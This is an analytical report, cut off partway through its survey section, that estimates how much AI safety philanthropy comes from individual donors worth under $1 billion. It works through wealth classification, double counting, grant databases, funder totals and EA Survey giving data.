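# Estimating the share of AI safety funding that comes from non-billionaire individual donors

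## Who counts as a non-billionaire donor, and the total the share is taken of

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in it study how to make them follow their users' intentions, test them for dangerous abilities, and advise governments on rules. Some work at AI companies or universities, but many work at small nonprofits that depend on donations. Most recorded donations come from a few very rich people. Nobody publishes an official figure for what everyone else gives, but guesses range from under 1% of the total to perhaps 10%.

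Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the biggest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. The 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers and donors, lists nine more funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors; Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that makes small grants, many of them for AI safety. The digest doesn't list ordinary donors separately. Their money is included under the funds and platforms they use, and is missing from the digest when they give directly to a charity.

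### The share as a fraction

Let N be the money that individuals worth less than $1 billion gave to AI safety in a year, and let L be all the other funding in the tally. The share is then

s = N / (N + L)

When N is much smaller than L, the share is close to N/L, so doubling N nearly doubles the share and doubling L nearly halves it. For example, if N is $20 million and L is $480 million, the share is 4%. Raising N to $40 million increases the share to 7.7%, while raising L to $960 million instead reduces it to 2%.

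Moving a donor from L to N leaves the total unchanged and raises the share by that donor's whole gift divided by the total. Reclassifying one rich donor can therefore change the share more than a large error in the figures for thousands of ordinary donors.

### The wealth line, and where Jaan Tallinn falls

In this report, a non-billionaire individual donor is a person with a net worth under $1 billion who gives their own money, directly or through an intermediary. The $1 billion cutoff is a convention. Newspapers and magazines track fortunes above it, so outsiders can usually identify the people who belong in L. But it also puts someone worth $900 million who gives away $30 million a year in the same group as a schoolteacher who gives $200.

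A person's net worth depends on whether one counts money they have promised to give away. FutureSearch's late-2026 estimates of AI fortunes did not deduct the 80% of their equity that the co-founders of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, have pledged to give away. The estimates did exclude from chief executive Dario Amodei's fortune 4.6 million shares that he already holds in a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. Neither choice affects whether a founder worth some $23 billion counts as a billionaire. Such choices do matter for David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and now runs his own company. FutureSearch's median estimate of his net worth is $2.4 billion, but its low end is $600 million because most of his shares have not vested and he has pledged his equity proceeds to charity.

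The estimate depends most on how Tallinn is classified. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, updated in January 2025) put Tallinn's net worth at about $900 million. Taken literally, that figure makes SFF's grants non-billionaire money. For 2023, McAleese lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from LTFF. Non-billionaires supplied at least 37% of that total if Tallinn is in N, but if he is in L, they supplied less than LTFF's share of about 5%, since Open Philanthropy also paid into LTFF.

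Other estimates from those years disagree about whether he was a billionaire. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* called him one in April 2023. The Estonian business daily Äripäev put his wealth at €474 million in its 2024 rich list, according to its 2025 article *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, and at €644 million a year later, according to Baltic News' *Paper: Wise founders Käärmann and Hinrikus still Estonia's wealthiest people*.

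Most of the disagreement is about Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. He led the company's first large investment round in 2021, but the size of his holding was not public. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, Äripäev's *Tehisintellekti plahvatuslik tõus võis teha Jaan Tallinnast Eesti neljanda miljardäri* (2025) suggested that even a small stake might have made him Estonia's fourth billionaire. Äripäev first included the stake in its rich list a year later, according to *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid* (2026), and his estimated fortune jumped to €10.3 billion. Nearly €9.8 billion of that was Anthropic shares, according to ERR News' *Jaan Tallinn tops Äripäev rich list with €10.3bn net worth* (2026). Without the shares, he has about half a billion euros, roughly the same as in the older lists.

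The latest estimate, made by Forbes after Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, put his fortune at a little over $20 billion, with a stake of 1.15%, as CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reported later that month. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* gave $22.4 billion for the day of the debut, but the figure moves with the share price, and by 24 November the shares had traded below their $83 offer price. Some large holders face restrictions on sales for up to a year, so he cannot yet turn most of this into cash or grants. His exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Even so, his fortune would have to shrink by about 95% before he stopped being a billionaire.

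Tallinn was probably a billionaire by the spring of 2025, the year of the worked estimate. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion that March and $183 billion in September. If Tallinn held at least 1.15% throughout, his stake was worth at least $0.7 billion in March and $2.1 billion in September. (Later rounds diluted him, so his percentage in 2025 was higher unless he bought more shares along the way.) Äripäev found that his other assets were worth half a billion euros or more. A steep discount for unlisted shares could put his total wealth below $1 billion in March, but would be very unlikely to do so in September. Anthropic's co-founders, whose individual stakes FutureSearch estimates to be a similar size, probably became billionaires at about the same time.

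People who survey the field grouped Tallinn with the large funders even before he was clearly a billionaire. McAleese gives the $900 million figure for his wealth, yet lists SFF among the major funds, directly after Open Philanthropy, and keeps a separate line for individual donors. This grouping makes sense because most people who ask about the non-billionaire share want to know how far the field depends on a few individuals who could change their minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, names Tallinn as "the Funder of this round" and publishes his priorities as guidance for applicants, so a charity that relies on SFF is in effect relying on him. For years before 2025, though, there is a case for applying the wealth line strictly and counting him as a non-billionaire, and anyone compiling a historical series should state how they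 classified him.

Whether Tallinn counts as a non-billionaire still matters now that the totals are larger. SFF's 2025 round came to about $34 million, some 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The 2025 column of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up to roughly $550 million, including any overlaps. Putting Tallinn in N would add about five percentage points to the share, which is more than some guesses for all non-billionaires combined.

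### Small, mid-size and large donors

Non-billionaire donors have very little in common, so it helps to split them by how much they give to AI safety in a year. Small donors give under $10,000, mid-size donors give from $10,000 to just under $1 million, and large donors give $1 million or more. These cut-offs don't follow an official standard.

The bands correspond to different ways of giving. A small donor usually gives through a website or a monthly payment. A donor in the middle band can pay for a whole grant of the kind LTFF makes; McAleese put the median LTFF grant for AI safety at $25,000. Donors higher in that band can also get professional advice. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) invites anyone who wants to give $250,000 a year or more to get in touch. The top band includes people with fortunes in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, such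 as early employees of technology companies.

Giving of this sort is usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few donors account for most of the money. One person who gives $2 million contributes as much as 4,000 people who give $500 each. An estimate of N that misses three or four of the largest donors can be badly wrong, even if it is right about almost everyone else. The largest donors also have the most reason to stay anonymous.

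### Original source and channel

A gift's original source is the person whose money it was, and its channel is the fund, platform or adviser it passed through. Published tallies mostly group gifts by channel, because funds publish their grants and individuals do not.

A single grantmaker may distribute money from both billionaires and non-billionaires. Coefficient Giving spends Good Ventures' money and also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security. It does not say how wealthy those donors are, and someone with far less than a billion dollars can give $250,000 a year. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that began in 2026, receives money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others, and LTFF itself receives money from Open Philanthropy, SFF and private individuals.

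Double counting means adding the same dollar twice, once when a fund receives it and again when the fund grants it.

- A billionaire gives $900,000 straight to charities and $50,000 to the fund.
- A surgeon gives the fund $30,000.
- An engineer gives the fund $15,000.
- A teacher gives $5,000 straight to a charity.

The fund takes in $95,000 and grants all of it to charities. The four people gave $1,000,000 in total, $50,000 of it from non-billionaires, so the true non-billionaire share is 5%. Different ways of tallying these gifts can give different shares.

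| Method of counting | N | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' gifts only, by original source | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 5.0% |
| Donors' gifts plus the fund's grants, with the fund's grants in L | $50,000 | $1,095,000 | 4.6% |
| Donors' gifts plus the fund's grants, with the fund's grants in N | $145,000 | $1,095,000 | 13.2% |
| Charities' receipts, with the fund in L | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5% |
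| Charities' receipts, with the fund in N | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10.0% |

The second and third rows count the fund's $95,000 twice, once as gifts and once as grants. The last two rows avoid double counting and use the correct total, but one is off by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of two in the opposite direction, because each treats all the fund's money as coming from one kind of donor. Tracing each dollar to the person who first gave it fixes both errors.

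Where a fund publishes only its grants, splitting them in proportion to its sources of income gives an approximate result. In the example, the billionaire supplied 53% of the fund's money, so 53% of each grant is assigned to L. The result shifts slightly if the fund saves part of its income. If it had granted only $76,000 and kept the rest, this method would give $41,000 out of $981,000, or 4.2%.

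Real tallies have the same problem. McAleese avoided double counting by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. That works for estimating the size of the field but distorts the share, because it counts Moskovitz and Tuna's money as LTFF's. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave LTFF $3.1 million, and LTFF spent about $4.3 million on AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that some money may be counted in more than one row, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds the training organisation BlueDot Impact, but says this should not change the big picture much. That is surely right for a total above $500 million, but N may be only $10 million or $20 million, and attributing a $3 million overlap to the wrong donors would change it a great deal.

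Donor-advised funds follow the same rule. The money belongs in N if the person who put it into the account is worth less than $1 billion, and it counts when the account pays an AI safety charity, which may be years after the deposit. Amodei's 4.6 million shares had moved into such a fund by the time of FutureSearch's estimate, but that alone does not make them AI safety funding in any year. A harder problem is that donors often go unnamed (tax returns may show only the sponsoring charity), so nobody can classify their gifts by wealth. Gifts made outside these funds can have the same problem. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, and outsiders cannot tell whether the gift belongs in N or L.

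When an employer matches an employee's $1,000 donation, the employee's $1,000 goes into N and the employer's $1,000 into L. The company is the original source of the match, even though it pays only when an employee does. The same rule applies when a large funder does the matching. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-to-one matches, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describe pledges, new in 2025, to match outside donations at a rate such as 2-to-1. If that means two dollars from the funder for each outside dollar, a charity that raises $10,000 from its supporters receives $30,000, and only a third of it came from them. The supporters' gifts may have caused the rest in some cases, but s measures where money came from, not how much additional money a gift brings in.

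### What goes into the total

The biggest choice in defining L is whether to count only philanthropy. Governments, universities and AI companies also fund safety work, and they spend far more on it than individual donors do. McAleese's overview estimated that, in about 2023, four companies provided $32 million a year, academic funding came to $11 million, and two industry grant programmes provided $10 million each. Adding these to the $80 million from the three funds would, for any given N, reduce the share by more than two fifths. Including the £100 million that the British government announced the same year for its Foundation Model Taskforce would reduce it much further.

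These additions are also the least certain numbers in the tally. McAleese got the company figure by guessing how many safety researchers each company employed, multiplying by a typical salary, and doubling the result to cover overheads. The plausible range was $19 million to $54 million, and the estimate is old enough that its table gives Anthropic 164 employees. Double counting is a problem here too, because $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research came from Open Philanthropy.

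The total also depends on which work counts as AI safety. McAleese counted only research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff similarly separate philanthropy aimed at extreme risks from the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on bias, transparency and power. They concede that this division oversimplifies, since people on both sides are concerned with manipulation, misinformation and independent audits.

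Coefficient Giving uses the broader label "AI safety and security", under which it has supported tests of whether models can hack computer systems, public data on AI progress, think-tank work on chips, and introductory courses. It estimated that philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024 was about a twentieth of climate philanthropy in 2023, which was $9 billion to $15 billion. That implies $450 million to $750 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026 under the heading of AI resilience, which also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Counting all of that money would make the non-billionaire share lower in 2026 than in 2025, even if ordinary donors give more.

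Investments in companies with a safety mission are not donations. Tallinn paid about $60 million for his Anthropic shares, partly to have a say in how such companies develop AI, and CNBC's sources, as relayed by NDTV Profit, said he did not expect a profit. But he still owns the shares, and they have made him very rich.

From here on, "the share" is N divided by the total. The total is philanthropic money given in a calendar year for research, policy or training work on severe risks from advanced AI. Where funders' records have no finer categories, it includes everything they label "AI safety and security." It excludes government, academic and company spending. N is the part of the total that originally came from individuals worth less than $1 billion, including gifts through pooled funds and donor-advised funds. Tallinn counts as a large funder, so his money is in L. Political donations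 are in neither N nor L because they are not charity, they are recorded separately, and candidates who take a position on AI usually take positions on many other issues.

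## Grant databases and tallies of the large funders

Large funders publish most of their grants, so their giving (L) is far easier to measure than that of non-billionaire individuals (N). Several people have added up the published grants, but their totals for 2024 range from about $90 million to as much as $750 million, depending on what they included. If non-billionaires gave $10 million that year, they supplied about 10% of the field's money by the lowest total and just over 1% by the highest.

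### From grant lists to a yearly total

Calculating a yearly total requires combining several sources. Coefficient Giving and SFF post grants on their websites, American foundations report theirs on tax returns, and some charities announce what they have raised. Trace, a database that the funding platform Manifund launched in August 2026, combines all of these. *Announcing Trace* reports $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from over 700 funders at launch, and the total had reached $3.5 billion by November. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters its best guess for the whole fund and marks it as an estimate.

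Compilers also decide what to leave out. *OpenBook*, an older site with about 4,000 grants, removed some gifts from Bill and Melinda Gates and from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Those gifts dominated the data and had little to do with effective altruism, the charitable movement the site covered. Removing them makes sense on a site for browsing grants, but it can greatly change a total.

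The next step is to decide which grants are for AI safety. Funders sort grants by their own programmes, which rarely match those of other funders. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for meetings at which scientists from around the world discuss AI risks. Packard filed one under "Special Initiatives" and the other under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so a search for AI programmes would miss both. Trace mostly uses AI to tag grants by cause, and Manifund cautions that the tags may be wrong.

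Charities that work on several causes add more uncertainty. SFF's 2025 round gave $28.2 million to AI if one counts only groups that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million if one also counts all grants to groups that do some AI work.

The compiler then assigns each grant to a year. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the list that Open Philanthropy offered for download, gives one amount and one date per grant but not how long the money should last, so a five-year grant is counted entirely in the year it was awarded. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the example of an $11 million grant in 2021 that covered five years of work at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. McAleese thought such grants were why Open Philanthropy's total varied so much from year to year.

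Multi-year grants are now much bigger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Counted by award date, the two grants add at least $138 million to the 2026 total, but if they are spread evenly over their terms, they add about $58 million a year.

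A tally that counts large funders' multi-year grants in full in the year they are awarded understates the non-billionaire share when those funders are expanding, because the awards include money that won't be paid until later years, while small donors mostly pay at once. Suppose a funder awards three-year grants worth $30 million in one year, $60 million in the next and $120 million in the third, and pays a third of each grant per year. In the third year it awards $120 million but pays out only $70 million. If non-billionaires gave $5 million that year, their share would be 4% by award date and 6.7% by payment date. When funding stays level, the difference evens out, because payments from old grants make up for the parts of new grants that fall in later years.

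Some funders' figures are even further from the amounts they have paid. SFF publishes recommendations, and it has since revised the announced total for its 2026 main round down by about $1.4 million. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a press report cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

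Finally, the compiler removes transfers between funders to avoid counting them twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money for urgent grants, gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. This money appears in both AISTOF's total and Manifund's, where it makes up about 30% of the $5.9 million donated that year. Charities' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to an AI safety research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others, and much of that money is also in the funders' own lists. The announcement came out in January 2026 but the commitments date from 2025, so a compiler could also put the money in the wrong year.

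### McAleese's tally for the years to 2024

Before McAleese, the Centre for Effective Altruism had estimated AI safety spending at about $9 million for 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put it at about $40 million for 2019. McAleese worked from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds, and updated the result in January 2025. The total for 2024 in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* was $111.2 million:

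| Source | 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| SFF | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| LTFF | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund (run by an industry body) | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

Without the government and company money, which this report leaves out of the total, $88.3 million remains.

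McAleese's chart of yearly totals has no separate category for individual donors. It covers mainly the big funds, and the overview describes it as probably conservative for that reason. (McAleese separately guessed that individuals give at least $1 million a year.) The only private gifts in the chart are very large ones, listed under "Other", such as cryptocurrency donations of $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from advanced technology. But the chart omits an even larger cryptocurrency donation of $665 million that FLI received in 2021, about eight times what Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF together spent on AI safety in 2023.

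The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November and recipients had to return many of the later donations, so McAleese's tally includes the fund's grants only up to the beginning of August. The $32 million figure could still be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it announced.

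SFF's own figures suggest that McAleese's 2024 total was too low. SFF's homepage chart shows $33 million for 2023, close to McAleese's $30 million for AI alone, but $41 million for 2024, more than twice the $19.9 million McAleese found for all of SFF's causes. McAleese finished the update just after 2024 ended and may have missed grants that SFF made outside its main round or published later.

### The 2025 total, line by line

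The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is broader and more recent. Its 2025 entries totaled about $554 million in the summer of 2026 and about $566 million in the 1 November edition.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its public grant lists |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A staff member's post |
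| SFF | 35 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A forum page about the funder |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Announcement of one grant programme |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Platform data |
| LTFF (now the Transformative AI Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Public grants database |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | |
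| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Some of the figures are uncertain, as three of the changes since the summer show. The figure for AISTOF rose from $10 million to $15 million, LTFF's fell from $3 million to $1.2 million, and Coefficient's rose from $400 million to $409 million.

The figures for Longview, AISTOF and Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare) are the hardest to check. Together they come to $105 million, nearly a fifth of the total. Longview directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, of which its staff member attributed $60 million to AI. *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF* explains that Longview sends its private funds' reports only to donors, so outsiders can't rebuild that figure from individual grants. AISTOF publishes no yearly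 accounts. Trace's estimate of its total giving to date is $47 million, of which the database itemises only 9%.

LTFF's small figure is much more reliable, even though the fund's database lacks about 123 of its 823 grants since 2017. For 2025, the database and a separate payout chart both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

Coefficient accounts for more than 70% of the total. Its figure combines $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund, which is not limited to AI. Counting only the AI fund, using about $29 million for SFF's AI grants, and subtracting AISTOF's gifts through Manifund lowers the 2025 total to about $474 million. The overlap between Coefficient and BlueDot hardly affects the 2025 total because BlueDot gave away less than $10,000 that year, although it received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

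The table omits some funders, and adding them pushes the total back up. FLI made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and Packard gave $300,000. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025. A reasonable range for large funders and pooled funds is therefore about $475 million to $600 million, not counting grants that Coefficient has not published.

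### Expectations for 2026

Expected funding for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, so non-billionaires would have to more than triple their giving to keep the same share. The summer estimate was about $1.78 billion, but the figures for some funders have changed much more than the total. Longview's fell by about $150 million because the two estimates used different sources. Longview's website showed its total giving to AI rising from $89 million at the end of the previous year to $266 million in June, and for the summer estimate the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled that half-year increase. The current estimate uses a target from Longview's hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. SFF's figure more than doubled, and Astralis was added with $100 million.

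SFF's 2026 round was its first with more than one funder, so SFF's total no longer measures Tallinn's giving alone. SFF recommended $63.1 million in the main round, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29.0 million. The change doesn't affect the non-billionaire share, since both men count as large funders.

Some of the 2026 lines also overlap, because Lightcone Commons and BlueDot pass on money from other funders in the table. Removing both lines entirely would cut the total by only $56 million, or about 3%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a bigger problem. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience, which is broader than AI safety, and by 1 November it had not published a list of the grants.

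### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving's climate comparison provides a check on these totals that doesn't require adding up grants. Its ratio of about 20 to 1 implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. McAleese's philanthropic total for that year was $88 million, about a fifth of the low end of that range.

The Coefficient line accounts for about $104 million of that shortfall of at least $360 million, more than any other line. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, compared with McAleese's figure of $63.6 million. McAleese counted research on risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient's figure also includes security work and programmes that bring people into the field. Some grants from late 2024 were also probably not yet public in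 January 2025.

Newer information about the other funders makes it possible to redo the 2024 total:

| Funder | McAleese, $ million | With later figures, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 168 |
| SFF | 13.2 | 35 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not counted | 30 |
| AISTOF | not counted | 7 |
| FLI | 5 | 5 |
| LTFF | 4 | 4 |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **88** | **252** |

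The SFF figure is based on the assumption that 86% of SFF's money went to AI in 2024, as it did in 2025. Longview's figure is an approximate maximum, since its 2025 total was more than double its 2024 total. AISTOF's $7 million is also a maximum, because it is all that remains of Trace's estimate after subtracting the amounts for 2025 and 2026.

That is about $200 million short of the bottom of Coefficient's range. Some of the difference may be AI policy grants, which Coefficient doesn't mention in its description of the $168 million. The tally also has no 2024 figure for Macroscopic, and foundations like Packard give to AI safety under other headings. Coefficient also advises private donors and may know about gifts that aren't listed publicly.

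Coefficient's comparison is also loose. It uses climate giving from 2023 and AI giving from 2024, and Coefficient didn't publish a breakdown of the AI giving. If the true AI total were $250 million, climate philanthropy would have been 36 to 60 times as large. Coefficient sees more of the field than anyone else, so it's hard to believe it would have called that 20 times. But a round ratio in an appeal for new funders can't establish the total either. For 2024, $250 million can be traced to particular funders, and the true total was probably higher.

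### Is half of Coefficient's giving missing?

In 2025, people who compile grant data estimated that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the foundation's grants for catastrophic risks that year. One compiler had concluded that giving connected with effective altruism had been falling since 2022, but withdrew the conclusion after adding more funders and allowing for the missing grants.

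Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants in its databases, usually within a few months of the award, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant. In rare cases it does not publish a grant at all, because publicity could endanger the grantee or weaken work in a politically sensitive setting.

The delay is easiest to see in 2026. By early November the two funds listed about $287 million of grants for the year, although Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million to its AI work in August alone. The database still lacked the $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which Coefficient had announced in July. It also lacked the Redwood grant and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute. These three grants total more than $240 million, nearly as much as all the grants it listed.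 The database can therefore easily miss half of a year's spending before the year ends, and the estimate from 2025 was reasonable at the time.

The estimate that half of the AI fund's grants are missing from its public list no longer fits the figures for 2025. Coefficient Giving puts its commitments that year at $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the AI fund's public list has reached $324 million, a gap of $27 million, or about 8%. The true gap could be larger if the $351 million leaves out policy grants that the list includes, or smaller if some fieldbuilding money is in the GCR Opportunities Fund. But if half the grants were still missing, the AI fund's real total would be about $650 million, some $300 million more than Coefficient reports for this work, and policy grants would have to account for nearly all of the difference. That is very unlikely, because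 Coefficient directed only a little over $1 billion in 2025 across about a dozen causes, including global health. A shortfall of tens of millions of dollars is much more plausible.

Coefficient's list of 2025 grants has kept changing long after the year ended. In July 2026 it showed 184 grants from the AI fund for 2025, and by October it showed 189. Over two weeks in September, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. A tally of Coefficient's giving should therefore include the download date, and a figure for the current year is close to useless.

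### How much the lists reveal about N

The lists give a fair lower bound for L of about $364 million, the part of the $474 million above that came from Coefficient's AI fund, SFF's AI grants and Schmidt Sciences. The remaining $110 million came from Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF, Manifund and LTFF, whose grant records don't include the original donors' wealth. Non-billionaires could therefore have supplied anywhere from none to about 23% of the $474 million. The grant lists don't narrow that range, but the true share is surely well below 23%, since Longview looks for clients who can give at least $1 million a year and some of its donors may be billionaires.

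Even the $364 million may include some non-billionaire money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter's total doesn't separate billionaires from other wealthy donors. If a tenth of it came from non-billionaires and went to AI safety, that would be over $20 million, possibly as much as all the small and mid-size donors gave.

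Lightcone Commons disclosed more about its donors than is usual. The tentative list of pledges in its July 2026 launch post included about $200,000 from Timothy Telleen-Lawton and $100,000 from Andreas Stuhlmüller, millions from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. The listed pledges totaled roughly $24 million, but Lightcone Commons now expects to grant about $45 million in the round. Its website still names Telleen-Lawton and Stuhlmüller but no longer gives their amounts or mentions the anonymous donors.

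## Surveys that ask people what they gave

Grant lists often don't show whose money was given. Surveys fill this gap by asking donors what they gave. The main one is the EA Survey, which covers the effective altruism (EA) community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI one of the world's most serious problems.

The survey last collected donation amounts in 2020, for gifts made in 2019. Those answers suggest that community members who were not billionaires gave roughly $1.7 million to $5.25 million to AI safety that year. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, because a handful of people gave most of the money.

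### How the survey works

Surveys of the EA community went out about every 15 months from 2014 to 2020, with none in 2016, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. The community has no membership list to sample from at random, so the organisers ask other groups to share a link, and anyone who identifies with effective altruism can answer. McCormick lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, the blog Slate Star Codex, 80,000 Hours, a London group and a charity evaluator among those that publicised the 2017 survey. In 2020 the analysts recorded which link each respondent had followed, and Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* uses this to compare the age, income and engagement of people recruited in different ways. Nobody knows how closely the respondents resemble the community as a whole.

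Respondents reported roughly how much they had given in the previous year, how much they planned to give in the current one, and what they earned. They could then enter amounts for charities on a list, which in 2018 had 15 names and a space for others.

To get totals by cause, the analysts sorted the charities into groups. The code in Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, a technical supplement to the 2020 results, shows that the group "Long term & AI" contained only two recipients, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and LTFF. A write-in gift to a university AI safety centre would have been counted under "Other". LTFF also makes grants unrelated to AI, so the group misses some AI safety gifts and includes some money for other causes.

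### What people reported giving

Thomas reported that 1,019 people in the 2017 survey gave a total of more than $6.6 million in 2015 and more than $9.8 million in 2016. The next three surveys had more respondents.

| Year of giving | People who answered | Total reported | Median, leaving out newcomers | Money from the largest donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,891 | about $18 million | $832 | 57% from 0.7% of donors |
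| 2018 | about 1,700 | $16.1 million | $990 | 57% from 1.3% of donors |
| 2019 | 1,423 | $10.7 million | $761 | 60% from 1.3% of donors |

The first total is approximate because it comes from the percentages published with the 2018 survey. The medians leave out people who joined the community in the year of the survey. With newcomers included, the median was $684 for 2018 and $528 for 2019.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* breaks down the 2018 gifts by size. The 55% of donors who gave $1,000 or less supplied 1.4% of the money. Those who gave between $1,000 and $10,000 supplied 14%, and those who gave between $10,000 and $100,000 supplied 28%. The remaining 57%, about $9.1 million, came from about 22 people who each gave more than $100,000.

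Of the 2,056 respondents to the 2020 survey, 55.5% reported a donation in 2019, 13.7% reported giving nothing, and 30.8% left the question blank. The six people with incomes of $1 million or more gave 35% of the money. British respondents were 11% of the sample but gave 41% of the total, which Rethink Priorities attributes to a few very large gifts.

The fall from $16.1 million to $10.7 million between the last two surveys is therefore weak evidence that the community became less generous. The number of respondents fell by 16% and the total they reported giving fell by 34%, but two or three large donors skipping the second survey could explain why the total fell more.

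### How much of it went to AI safety

Only the 2020 survey provided a usable dollar figure for AI safety. In the 2017 survey, charities working on the far future received less money than those for any other cause, although McCormick suggests this may be partly because the list included only two far-future charities. About 11% of male donors and under 2% of female donors had given to one of these.

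The write-up of the 2018 survey ranked MIRI among the four charities with the most individual donors, but neither it nor the 2019 write-up gave a percentage for AI. The 2019 write-up ranked the combined EA Funds as the third-largest recipient, without separating LTFF from the funds for global health, animal welfare and community building. Global poverty came first with 39%. Rethink Priorities describes that as a share of "those who reported donations to specific charities", so the figure may refer to donors rather than dollars.

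For 2019, respondents reported $418,403 in gifts to MIRI and LTFF. Three percentages describe this money, and they are easy to mix up:

- 18.2% of the people who named a recipient gave to MIRI or LTFF (78 out of 429).
- 5.6% of the individual gifts that people listed went to the two organisations.
- About 12% of the money with a named recipient went to them.

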